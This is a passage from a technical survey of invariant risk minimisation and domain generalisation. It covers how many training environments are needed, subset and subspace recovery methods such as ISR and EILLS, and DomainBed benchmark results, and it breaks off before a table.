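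They also trained predictors with the IRM penalty on data with three stable and six spurious features. The stable features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. For the test, they reversed the means of all the spurious features. With fewer than seven environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM in most runs, and with seven or more it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because only one misleading direction remains at that point and the optimiser can fail to find it. The threshold describes real training fairly well in this model. Even with enough environments, though, training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

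### A nonlinear featurizer that switches

A linear featurizer treats all inputs in the same way, so a new environment tests it everywhere. A nonlinear featurizer can treat familiar inputs differently from unfamiliar ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. When all variances are 1, the construction has four steps:

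1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around its mirror image $-\mu_e$, where $\epsilon$ is a number greater than 1. These are the centres of the spurious features for the two labels.
2. If the spurious features of an input fall inside any of the balls, output the stable features and replace the spurious ones with zeros.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, output every feature.
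4. Apply the classifier that ERM would choose for the full set of features.

Inside the balls, the result is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it is the ERM predictor.

The balls contain almost all the training data because a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions is concentrated at a nearly constant distance from its mean. With 100 spurious dimensions, a typical point is about 10 units from the mean. At $\epsilon = 2$ the radius is 14.1. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

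$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right) = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.0000037,$$

or about 4 in a million. A training set of 60,000 examples would probably contain none of these points.

Only the points outside the balls contribute to the gradient in the IRM penalty. The gradient therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $p_\epsilon$, and the penalty roughly in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, which is about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ here. The exact bound also includes a factor that grows with the number of dimensions and the size of the means, but the exponential soon outweighs it. Using spurious features outside the balls lowers the training error by an amount roughly proportional to $p_\epsilon$. For any fixed penalty weight, this reduction can exceed the penalty once there are enough dimensions, giving the switching predictor a lower objective value than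 the truly invariant one.

The predictor fails on test environments far from all the training means and their mirror images. With three training environments and a test mean at least 34 units from all of these, the theorem guarantees that the predictor agrees with ERM on about 97% of test inputs. If the spurious features also point strongly towards the wrong label, its error rate is at least 94%. This requires ERM's weights on the spurious features to work reasonably well in every training environment, as one would expect where people use IRM.

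Exactly reversing one training environment would not cause the failure, because $-\mu_e$ is also the centre of a ball in which the predictor ignores the spurious features. The predictor fails only if the test environment combines reversed features in a way that the training data did not cover. In the linear example, a simple reversal was enough to cause failure.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear case. They add that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, ERM or worst-case training should do just as well.

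### Overlap between environments

Kamath and colleagues object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the featurizer to memorise where the training data lie. This limits where the theorem applies, and it does not cover Colored MNIST. In that dataset, every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training environments, and only the relation between colour and label changes at test time. The test images therefore contain nothing that a featurizer could use to behave differently on them.

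The example also weakens the claim that ERM should do well once the training data cover enough. In Colored MNIST, the training data cover all the inputs but not all the relations between inputs and label, and ERM fails while IRMv1 can succeed.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that IRM can help only if the environments overlap in feature space. In their example, one environment contains photographs of birds and another contains sketches. If even the right featurizer maps them to separate regions of feature space, the constraint rules nothing out, as in the earlier example of X-rays printed with the hospital's name. They expect IRM to be more useful when the features overlap strongly and ERM models trained separately on each environment disagree, which suggests that the models rely on spurious features.

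### Why two environments can be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues called their linear theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in such problems, only a featurizer that extracts the stable features can make the average label match in two different environments.

Kamath and colleagues proved a version of this for problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. They assume that numerical parameters describe each environment, as the colour noise does in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, and that the probabilities are analytic functions of those parameters. The behaviour of an analytic function on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Under these assumptions, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify every predictor that satisfies the exact IRM constraint in all environments. If the probabilities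 are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation between inputs and labels can start to change just outside the range they cover.

This is compatible with the counterexample in which two environments failed. With finitely many inputs, a featurizer can group them in only finitely many ways, and a wrong grouping will almost always give different average labels in two environments. With continuous features, there are infinitely many directions, and the learner can tune the direction to match whichever two environments it has, which it cannot do with a single colour bit. For infinitely many inputs, the theorem of Kamath and colleagues requires a region of training environments instead of two. It requires the same for the scalar version of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, even with finitely many inputs.

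The words "almost any" also allow exceptions. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs small examples with two measured features. With two environments, two different sets of features are invariant, and adding a third environment leaves only one invariant set.

Even with enough environments, training still needs enough data. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on two environments of Colored MNIST with different numbers of images. They also made a variant in which the colour depends on the random label flips instead of the label, so a hidden common cause links colour and label. The table gives test error in per cent. A rule that uses only the digit would have a 25% error.

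| Training images | Original, ERM | Original, IRMv1 | Hidden common cause, ERM | Hidden common cause, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 |

With 1,000 images, IRMv1 was not meaningfully better than ERM. With 60,000, it approached the digit-only rule on the original task, while ERM hardly improved. With the hidden common cause, IRMv1 was still only slightly better than guessing. Two environments were therefore enough for the original task, but only with a large sample.

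The required number also depends on what the learner has to achieve. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork (2025) studies environments drawn at random from a family, where the goal is reasonably low error on every environment in that family. The number needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is closely tied to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. Any class that is learnable from a single distribution in the standard theory is also learnable in this setting. This is consistent with IRM's threshold, which applies to a learner that has to be safe against arbitrary changes in the spurious features, because a predictor in Dwork's setting may use any feature that works throughout the family.

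### What the existence of a bad solution implies

The linear result predicts more about training than the nonlinear one. With fewer environments than the linear threshold, the best solution of the IRM problem uses spurious features, so a perfect optimiser would find a bad predictor. The experiment with six spurious features largely agrees with this. The nonlinear theorem proves that a bad predictor with a very small penalty exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments tested only the linear threshold.

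To match the construction, a network would have to learn the odd rule of ignoring the background in every familiar picture but using it when it is unlike anything in training. If the training set contains no points outside the balls, no example encourages or discourages this switch, so the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its architecture, initial weights and optimiser. The theorem therefore shows that the IRM objective alone cannot guarantee success for a sufficiently flexible featurizer, but it is much weaker evidence that trained networks will fail in this particular way.

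The same gap exists for ordinary training. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a transformer that learns to add three-digit binary numbers without error. It may have learned the general method of carrying, memorised a table of sums, or learned a method that works for three digits but fails for four. The training objective does not distinguish between these because it does not constrain what the model does with inputs outside the training range.

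A bias towards simple functions might favour the invariant predictor, since ignoring the background everywhere is simpler than switching, but it can also favour the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a regression with more inputs than samples in which the stable rule needs coefficients of around a million, while the spurious rule needs coefficients of about a millionth or less. A learner biased towards small coefficients will learn the spurious rule unless the invariance penalty prevents it.

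Two training environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but this is weak evidence that two are enough for photographs. The spurious feature in Colored MNIST has only two values, and both appear in every training environment. In photographs, backgrounds vary continuously, and a new location can contain scenery unlike any in the training pictures.

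## Learning invariance from few environments under stronger assumptions

In the linear model of the previous section, IRM finds the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than spurious features. The IRM constraint checks only whether one classifier is best in every environment. It ignores how the features are distributed. Methods that use more of the information in the environments can work with fewer of them, but each depends on an extra assumption about what stays constant.

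### A change that the IRM constraint misses

Take two spurious features whose means for positive labels are $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. Both features have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Now combine them:

$$\tilde{z} = -0.113\,z_{e,1} + 0.396\,z_{e,2}.$$

For positive labels, the spurious feature $\tilde{z}$ has mean 0.17 and variance 0.17 in the first environment, and mean 0.68 and variance 0.68 in the second. The best weight on $\tilde{z}$ (twice the mean divided by the variance) is 2 in both environments, so $\tilde{z}$ satisfies the IRM constraint. Suppose a stable feature also has mean 1 and variance 1, which gives 84% accuracy alone. Adding $\tilde{z}$ raises accuracy to 86% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so IRM will not select the rule that uses only the stable feature. Reversing the means of $\tilde{z}$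 in the second environment then lowers the accuracy of the rule that uses both features to 60%.

A learner that compared variances would see that $\tilde{z}$ had changed fourfold. The next two methods make this kind of comparison.

### Matching features in rounds

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the stable features have the same distribution in every environment for a given label. The covariance matrix of the spurious features may be arbitrary, except that each environment adds its own random noise to it. Their algorithm works as follows:

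1. Divide the training environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the features of each class have matching second moments (averages of squares and products). Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat the search within the remaining directions, using a new group each time, until there are only as many directions as stable features.
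4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

Stable directions match in every group, so every round keeps them. A spurious direction can match in one group by coincidence, but it is unlikely to match again in the next, where the noise is independent. With high probability each round at least halves the number of spurious directions, so removing 1,000 of them takes about ten rounds. The paper gives the total number of environments as $O(\log d_e)$ for $d_e$ spurious features. In the proof, however, the number of environments needed in each round also grows logarithmically, so the total is nearer to $(\log d_e)^2$, which is still far below $d_e$ when $d_e$ is large. The user has to know the number of stable features, and the theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment.

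The random covariances do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove this with a geometric argument. Let $u$ be a set of weights on the spurious features alone, with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$ for positive labels. Up to a constant factor, the weights pass IRM's test in environment $e$ if

$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e.$$

With two spurious features, each environment's solutions form an ellipse through the origin. Two ellipses that cross at the origin must cross again, and the second crossing is a rule that uses only spurious features but satisfies the invariance condition in both environments. The weights $(-0.113, 0.396)$ above are such a crossing. The proof extends this to any number of environments up to $d_e$, provided that the means are linearly independent. ERM can also fail with this few environments, because in some cases any linear classifier that is accurate enough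 in training gets at least half of its predictions wrong once the spurious means are reversed.

In a simulation with 3 stable and 32 spurious features, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy with 3 to 15 environments. It could not be applied directly to neural networks. On digit images with an added row of noisy pixels, matching without training the features on the labels would not have produced features that identify the digit. The researchers instead extended CORAL, an established method that trains for accuracy while penalising differences in feature means and covariances between environments. Matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last layer, but the theorem does not cover this variant.

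### Recovering the stable subspace

Matching requires a search over projections, which Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) replace with standard linear algebra in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. They use the same Gaussian model as Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the input is a fixed linear mixture $x = Az_c + Bz_e$ of stable features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_e$.

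Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, uses the average input among positive examples in each environment. This average is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$, where only $\mu_e$ changes, so any difference between environments comes from the spurious features. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate the average positive example in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these averages, which finds the directions in which they differ.
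3. Keep only the directions in which they do not differ.
4. Train a linear classifier by ERM on the data projected onto those directions.

Suppose the average positive examples in three environments are $(1,2,1)$, $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,1)$, where the first coordinate is the stable feature and the other two are spurious. The three points lie in a plane, and the only direction perpendicular to it is that of the stable feature. With the first two environments alone, the averages differ only along $(0,1,-1)$, so the spurious direction $(0,1,1)$ looks as stable as the stable feature. With $d_e$ spurious features, ISR-Mean therefore needs $d_e + 1$ environments, the same number as IRM. Its advantage over IRM is that its last step is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

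The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances. The covariance of the positive examples in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment from another cancels the stable part:

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

The directions with eigenvalue zero are those that contain no spurious features. Two environments are enough to find them, however many spurious features there are. In the example with variances 1 and 4 and unmixed inputs, the eigenvalues have absolute values 0, 3 and 3, and the stable direction is the one with eigenvalue 0.

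This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that every spurious feature has the same variance within an environment. If the brightness of the background had the same variance in both places but its colour did not, ISR-Cov would keep brightness as a stable feature. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs a constant number of environments, but dismiss it as "extremely brittle". Wang and colleagues say that algorithm is similar to ISR-Cov, which they try to make more robust on finite data by applying it to many pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces.

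More classes can also substitute for environments. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, show that if the spurious means of different classes move in independent directions, each of the $k$ classes reveals up to $E-1$ directions from $E$ environments, so the requirement becomes $(E-1)k \geq d_e$. The table gives the number of environments each guarantee requires with 100 spurious features.

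| Method | Main assumption beyond a linear mixture | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Spurious means and variances differ enough | 101 |
| ISR-Mean | Spurious means differ enough | 101 |
| ISR with ten classes | Class means also move independently | 11 |
| ISR-Cov | Every spurious variance changes | 2 |

The 2023 paper also gives a regression version that needs $d_e + 1$ environments. This version assumes that the stable features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every environment. It would learn nothing from the three-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, because every variable there has mean zero in both environments.

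### Subspace recovery on trained networks

Synthetic tests with five stable and five spurious features agreed with the theory. Wang and colleagues report that ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments, and that ISR-Cov matched it with two environments when the variances changed between them. IRMv1 needed more environments than ISR-Mean on the problems closest to the Gaussian model.

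Photographs and text are not linear mixtures of features, so the researchers applied the algorithms to features from trained networks. They trained a network, extracted the features from its last hidden layer, and replaced the final layer with the classifier from ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov. The three tasks were:

- Waterbirds, where the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is spurious;
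- CelebA, where it has to recognise blond hair and gender is spurious;
- MultiNLI, where it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are spurious.

Each task had two environments, one for each value of the spurious attribute. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy. Besides ERM, the researchers used reweighting, which gives rare groups more weight, and GroupDRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss.

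| Task | Training | Original classifier (%) | ISR-Mean (%) | ISR-Cov (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| | GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
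| | GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

The gains were large for networks trained with ERM and mostly small for the others. In all three tasks, ERM followed by either algorithm did worse than GroupDRO alone. On CelebA, ISR-Cov also lowered the ERM network's average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

Some of the gain may come from retraining the last layer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that retraining it on balanced data can match or beat GroupDRO. A test with CLIP, a large pretrained image model, also suggests this. On Waterbirds, a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, but reweighting the plain classifier raised it to 82.5%.

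These experiments do not test accuracy in an unseen environment, because every group in the test data also occurs in the training data. The researchers also used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. With two environments, the averages of one class can reveal only one spurious direction, so the theory does not explain why ISR-Mean works on networks with many spurious features.

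### From a narrow range of environments to a wide one

Another kind of assumption concerns how environments are related. Kamath and colleagues showed that almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM, assuming that there are finitely many inputs and labels and that the probabilities are analytic functions of a few settings, such as the level of colour noise.

The proof treats each featurizer as a way of grouping the inputs. The difference between a group's average labels in two environments is an analytic function of the environments' settings, so it is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. If a grouping is not invariant, at least one of its groups therefore has different average labels in almost any two environments. Because there are finitely many groupings, almost any two environments are enough to detect all the non-invariant ones.

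This argument fails for the scalar version of IRM, where the candidates are predictors with continuous outputs. There are infinitely many candidates, each with its own rare exceptions, and together these exceptions can cover every pair. The proof for this version therefore requires a whole region of training environments.

Continuity alone is too weak an assumption in either case. Suppose the settings run from 0 to 1, and colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time at every setting below 1/4 but increasingly often above it. Colour would look stable even if the training data covered every environment below 1/4. Real equipment can behave like this. For example, daytime pictures from a camera that switches to infrared in low light show no sign of the switch.

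### Environment invariant linear least squares

When somebody has already measured the relevant variables, a method can choose among them instead of constructing features. Invariant causal prediction does this by testing subsets, but it often returns too few variables. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the tests with a single objective, known as EILLS:

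$$\min_\beta\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)\,X_j^e\big]\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is zero if, in every environment, the remaining error is uncorrelated with each variable that has a nonzero coefficient in the rule. An effect of $Y$ may therefore stay correlated with the error as long as the rule leaves it out.

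In the three-variable example, the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a penalty of zero and a total error of 30. Every rule that uses $X_2$ has a penalty of at least 0.178, and no rule has a total error below 1.875. EILLS therefore selects the causal rule once $\gamma$ is above about 158. The change in noise between the environments made invariant causal prediction reject the true cause, but it does not prevent EILLS from selecting it.

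The method works if least-squares regression on any subset of variables containing a spurious one gives different coefficients in at least two environments. A variable is spurious if, on the pooled data, it is correlated with the error of the true rule. Fan and colleagues prove that under this identification condition, EILLS finds the true coefficients if $\gamma$ is large enough and the data are unlimited. With finite data and a fixed number of variables, its error shrinks at the best rate possible for ordinary linear regression.

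Two environments can satisfy this condition no matter how many variables there are. In the earlier example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ and unit variances, IRM could use the diagonal combination because it looked the same in both environments. EILLS tests each variable in a rule separately. Regressing the label on the two spurious features gives coefficients of 0.33 and 0.17 in one environment and 0.17 and 0.33 in the other, so the pair fails this test.

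The condition can still fail by coincidence. Gu and colleagues discuss a case in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ equals $sY$ plus noise, with $s = 1/2$ in one environment and $s = 2$ in the other. The noise terms are independent, and $Y$ and the noise in $X_2$ both have variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives the coefficient $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both environments. The total squared error of this rule is 0.8 + 0.2, and that of the causal rule is 0.5 + 0.5, so EILLS cannot distinguish them. A third environment with $s = 1$ would give a coefficient of 0.5, which would allow EILLS to reject the rule based on $X_2$.

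### The cost of finding an invariant set

EILLS needs few environments but a lot of computation, because its guarantee applies to the best solution over all subsets of variables. Gu and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard.

The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of three-part logical conditions. For each list, the researchers construct two covariance matrices whose invariant subsets correspond one-to-one to the satisfying assignments. A fast method for finding invariant subsets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

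The problem remains hard even when the identification condition rules out competing answers, although this part of the proof uses a randomised construction. It also remains hard when each variable is correlated with only a few others, and when every non-invariant subset differs clearly between environments. More data would not help. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reasonable error for every problem of this kind. Choosing a few relevant variables in ordinary regression is also hard in the worst case, but a simple convex penalty still gives good predictions there under mild conditions.

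Gu and colleagues propose a compromise. They add a penalty to the pooled squared error that is proportional to the size of each coefficient:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

The weight $w_k(j)$ is large if including variable $j$ makes the predictions differ strongly between environments, and $k$ limits the computation used to estimate it. A small $k$ is enough if the variables have a simple enough structure. Increasing $\gamma$ moves the solution gradually from ordinary least squares to the invariant rule, so a user who expects mild changes can choose a smaller $\gamma$ to keep some of the spurious information.

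ISR avoids the hardness result because it does not search over subsets. Its assumptions reduce the problem to finding eigenvectors, which is fast.

### The smallest and the largest invariant set

Several subsets can be invariant at once, and the right choice depends on the purpose. In an example from Gu and colleagues, $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$ whose strength changes between environments, and $X_4$ is irrelevant. Because the distributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ never change, all eight subsets of $\{X_1, X_2, X_4\}$, including the empty one, are invariant. With unit variances, the squared error is 6 for the empty set, 5 for $X_2$, 2 for $X_1$ and 1 for both causes. EILLS selects both causes because it minimises error among the invariant rules. Invariant causal prediction returns nothing because no variable appears in all eight subsets.

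The smallest invariant set in this example is empty, so it does not reveal the causes. Patel's result that the direct causes form the smallest invariant set assumes that the environments show both that sets containing an effect of $Y$ are not invariant and that sets omitting a direct cause are not invariant. The example meets the condition on effects but not the one on causes, because no environment changes $X_1$ or $X_2$. Even changing each cause may not be enough. If $Y$ depends on its causes through a curve that flattens out, a large change in one cause can push $Y$ onto the flat part, where the other causes have no visible influence.

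Patel tested how well this works with 1,000 variables, four direct causes and five environments. With 2,000 samples per environment, choosing the smallest accepted set recovered the causes exactly in 38% of runs. Taking the intersection of all accepted sets was more cautious and never included a false cause at that sample size. The lasso, a standard method for selecting variables from pooled data, found all four causes but added six false ones. A linear version of IRMv1 returned four variables, none of them causes. The test had only eight runs, all on simulated data, and a screening step lost some of the causes before the invariance tests began.

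### Data without environment labels

All of these methods need to know which environment each example came from. If nobody recorded this, an algorithm cannot in general make up for it by finding the split of the data that makes the relation between features and label differ most. The table gives a small example of why, in which digit and colour are independent given the label within each environment.

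| Situation | Environment | Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| A | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| B | 1 | 90% | 75% |
| B | 2 | 60% | 75% |

The digit is stable in situation A and the colour is stable in situation B. But pooling equal numbers of examples from both environments gives the same distribution of data in either situation. Digit and colour both agree with the label in 56.25% of cases, only the digit agrees in 18.75%, only the colour agrees in 18.75%, and neither agrees in 6.25%. No algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature is stable, however much data it has.

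Some other information has to break the tie. ZIN, a method that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses auxiliary variables $z$ recorded with each example, which might be the time or place of a photograph. Wang and colleagues, whose total-variation penalty appeared earlier, describe how it works. A function $\rho(z)$ assigns each example a set of weights over a chosen number of inferred environments. Training then solves, in outline,

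$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \Big[ R(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \max_{\rho} \sum_k \big\|\nabla_w R^{\rho_k}(w \circ \phi)\big\|^2 \Big],$$

where $R^{\rho_k}$ is the risk in the $k$-th inferred environment. The maximum looks for the division of the data that most clearly violates invariance, and the featurizer has to withstand it.

Suppose the two environments in situation A are morning and afternoon, and $z$ is the time of day. For squared loss, the rule that multiplies the colour bit by 0.5 has gradients of $-0.15$ in the morning and $0.15$ in the afternoon. The same rule applied to the digit has a gradient of zero in both, so the penalty correctly removes colour.

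If $\rho$ could also depend on the image and its label, it could put every example whose digit agrees with the label in one group and all the others in a second. The digit rule would then have gradients of $-0.25$ and $0.75$, the colour rule would have gradients of zero, and training would discard the stable feature. The auxiliary variables therefore have to reflect differences between environments without changing the relation between the stable features and the label. The algorithm cannot check this from the data, so someone who knows how the data arose has to judge it.

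Having environment labels for only some of the training data is less of a problem than having none. When Wang and colleagues kept the labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean raised the worst-group accuracy of the ERM network from 62.9% to 73.4%. With half of the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%.

### Low error in a typical new environment

A predictor can be useful without being invariant. For example, a company that runs hundreds of hospitals may only want a model that works in most of them. If the training environments, here hospitals, are a random sample, we can use statistics to work out how many the learner must sample before it can expect low error in a new one.

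Suppose the learner chooses from $N$ predictors and finds one that meets an error target in all $n$ sampled environments. A predictor that misses the target in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all environments has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of passing by luck. The probability that any of the $N$ predictors does so is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

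$$n \geq \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The formula gives about 100 environments for 1,000 predictors, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, assuming there is enough data to measure the error in each environment. The number of spurious features does not appear in the formula.

Neural networks offer infinitely many predictors, so a measure of flexibility has to replace $\ln N$. Dwork's 2025 paper introduced one such measure, the domain shattering dimension. Each predictor divides the environments into those where its error is acceptable and those where it is not. A dimension of this type measures how many environments a class of predictors can divide in every possible way. A class that can divide many environments in this way can fit the sampled ones by chance, so it needs a larger sample of environments.

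This guarantee can favour a spurious feature. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in 99 out of 100 environments, and only 10% of the time in the remaining one, while the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. If the target is an error of at most 20%, the colour rule meets it in 99% of environments and the digit rule never does. A learner should therefore use colour if the goal is low error in a typical environment, but the digit if it has to be safe in every environment. Exact IRM could identify the digit from two environments with different levels of colour noise.

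The guarantee is also weak when there are few environments. Even for a single predictor fixed in advance, success in three randomly chosen environments rules out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. Image collections for domain generalisation often have about four environments, which their creators chose by hand.

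## DomainBed and the strength of the plain baseline

The theory of IRM offers little guidance on photographs, where nobody knows how many spurious features there are. By 2020 many papers had reported scores on such data, but they were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of research on domain generalisation and found that the articles used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Some did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the choice may have relied on test data.

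Published accuracy on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, rose from 69.2% in 2017 to 87.8% in 2020. Much of this gain appears to come from better networks rather than newer algorithms. MLDG, a method from 2018, originally scored 70.0% but reached 84.9% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it with a modern network. V-REx rose from 71.1% to 84.9% in the same way.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, software for running every method under the same conditions. The 2020 preprint covers nine algorithms and 45,900 trained networks, while the version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000. Their results tables differ, so scores from one version are not comparable with scores from the other.

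### Seven datasets

| Dataset | What changes between environments | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label (90%, 80% or 10%) | 3 | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit, from 0° to 75° in steps of 15° | 6 | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Source collection (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 or VOC2007) | 4 | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Style (art, cartoon, photograph or sketch) | 4 | 9,991 | 7 |
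| Office-Home | Style (art, clip art, product picture or ordinary photograph) | 4 | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 4 | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Style (clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photograph or sketch) | 6 | 586,575 | 345 |

Researchers chose exactly how the environments differ in the two MNIST datasets, but nobody specified the differences in the other five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that the environment affects the relation between image and label only in Colored MNIST. Elsewhere it changes the images but probably not the correct labels, since a dog is labelled "dog" whether it appears in a painting or a photograph.

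DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the accuracy on the held-out environments. These averages conceal large differences between environments. ERM scores 97.2% on the photographs in PACS and 79.3% on the sketches. On DomainNet it scores 59.6% on photographs and 12.2% on quick drawings. Photographs may be easier partly because the networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

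The Colored MNIST average should be read with care because only one of its three cases, the one that hides the 10% environment, reproduces the test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed. ERM scores 10.0% in that case, compared with 71.7% when the 90% environment is hidden and 72.9% when the 80% environment is hidden. In the latter two cases, the training data include the 10% environment, where the colours are reversed. Colour then agrees with the label in about 45% and 50% of the pooled training examples, respectively, so it is nearly useless and ERM learns the digit.

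### One procedure for every algorithm

For each algorithm and hidden environment, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the data from each environment at random into 80% for training and final evaluation and 20% for choosing settings.
2. Train 20 networks with different hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size and any settings specific to the algorithm.
3. Choose one of the 20 with a fixed selection rule.
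4. Measure its accuracy on the larger part of the hidden environment.
5. Repeat everything three times with new splits, initial weights and hyperparameters.

DomainBed repeats the whole search, so the standard errors include variation from the settings drawn. Many earlier papers reported only the variation between random seeds. According to *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), the first of the 20 trials uses DomainBed's default settings and the other 19 use random ones.

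Testing 14 algorithms on each of 31 hidden environments, with 20 trials and three repetitions, requires 26,040 networks. Much of the remaining total presumably comes from leave-one-domain-out selection, which trains extra networks with a second environment held out. DomainBed also reports results for training-domain validation, which selects on held-out data from the training environments, and for oracle selection, which selects on data from the test environment.

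DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with weights pretrained on ImageNet for every dataset except the two based on MNIST. Training includes data augmentation, which alters each picture at random by cropping it, flipping it, changing its colours or occasionally turning it grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also changed Rotated MNIST so that each environment has its own digits. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to make every environment, so the test images are rotated copies of the training images.

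Twenty trials seem to be enough for ERM. A larger search on PACS with 100 trials gave 85.2% under training-domain validation, compared with 85.5% for the original search. But giving every method the same number of trials favours methods with fewer settings to search. IRM has two more than ERM, and the adversarial methods have even more.

### ERM against published results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared their ERM scores with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM was ahead on Rotated MNIST (98.0% against 97.2%), VLCS (77.5% against 75.9%) and Office-Home (66.5% against 65.5%), but behind on PACS (85.5% against 87.8%). ERM averaged 81.9% over the four datasets, against 81.6% for the best published results.

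ERM's lead of 0.3 points is small, and it comes from comparing one team's ERM results with scores reported by several others. More strikingly, ERM has no mechanism for domain generalisation, yet it matched the specialised methods on average, even though the comparison used the strongest competitor for each dataset. RSC, which discards the most active features during training, held the PACS record but scored only 85.2% in DomainBed, 2.6 points below its published figure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that stronger implementations of some competing methods might beat ERM.

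They also tested how much ERM's accuracy depended on its network and on data augmentation. The table gives this accuracy in per cent under training-domain validation.

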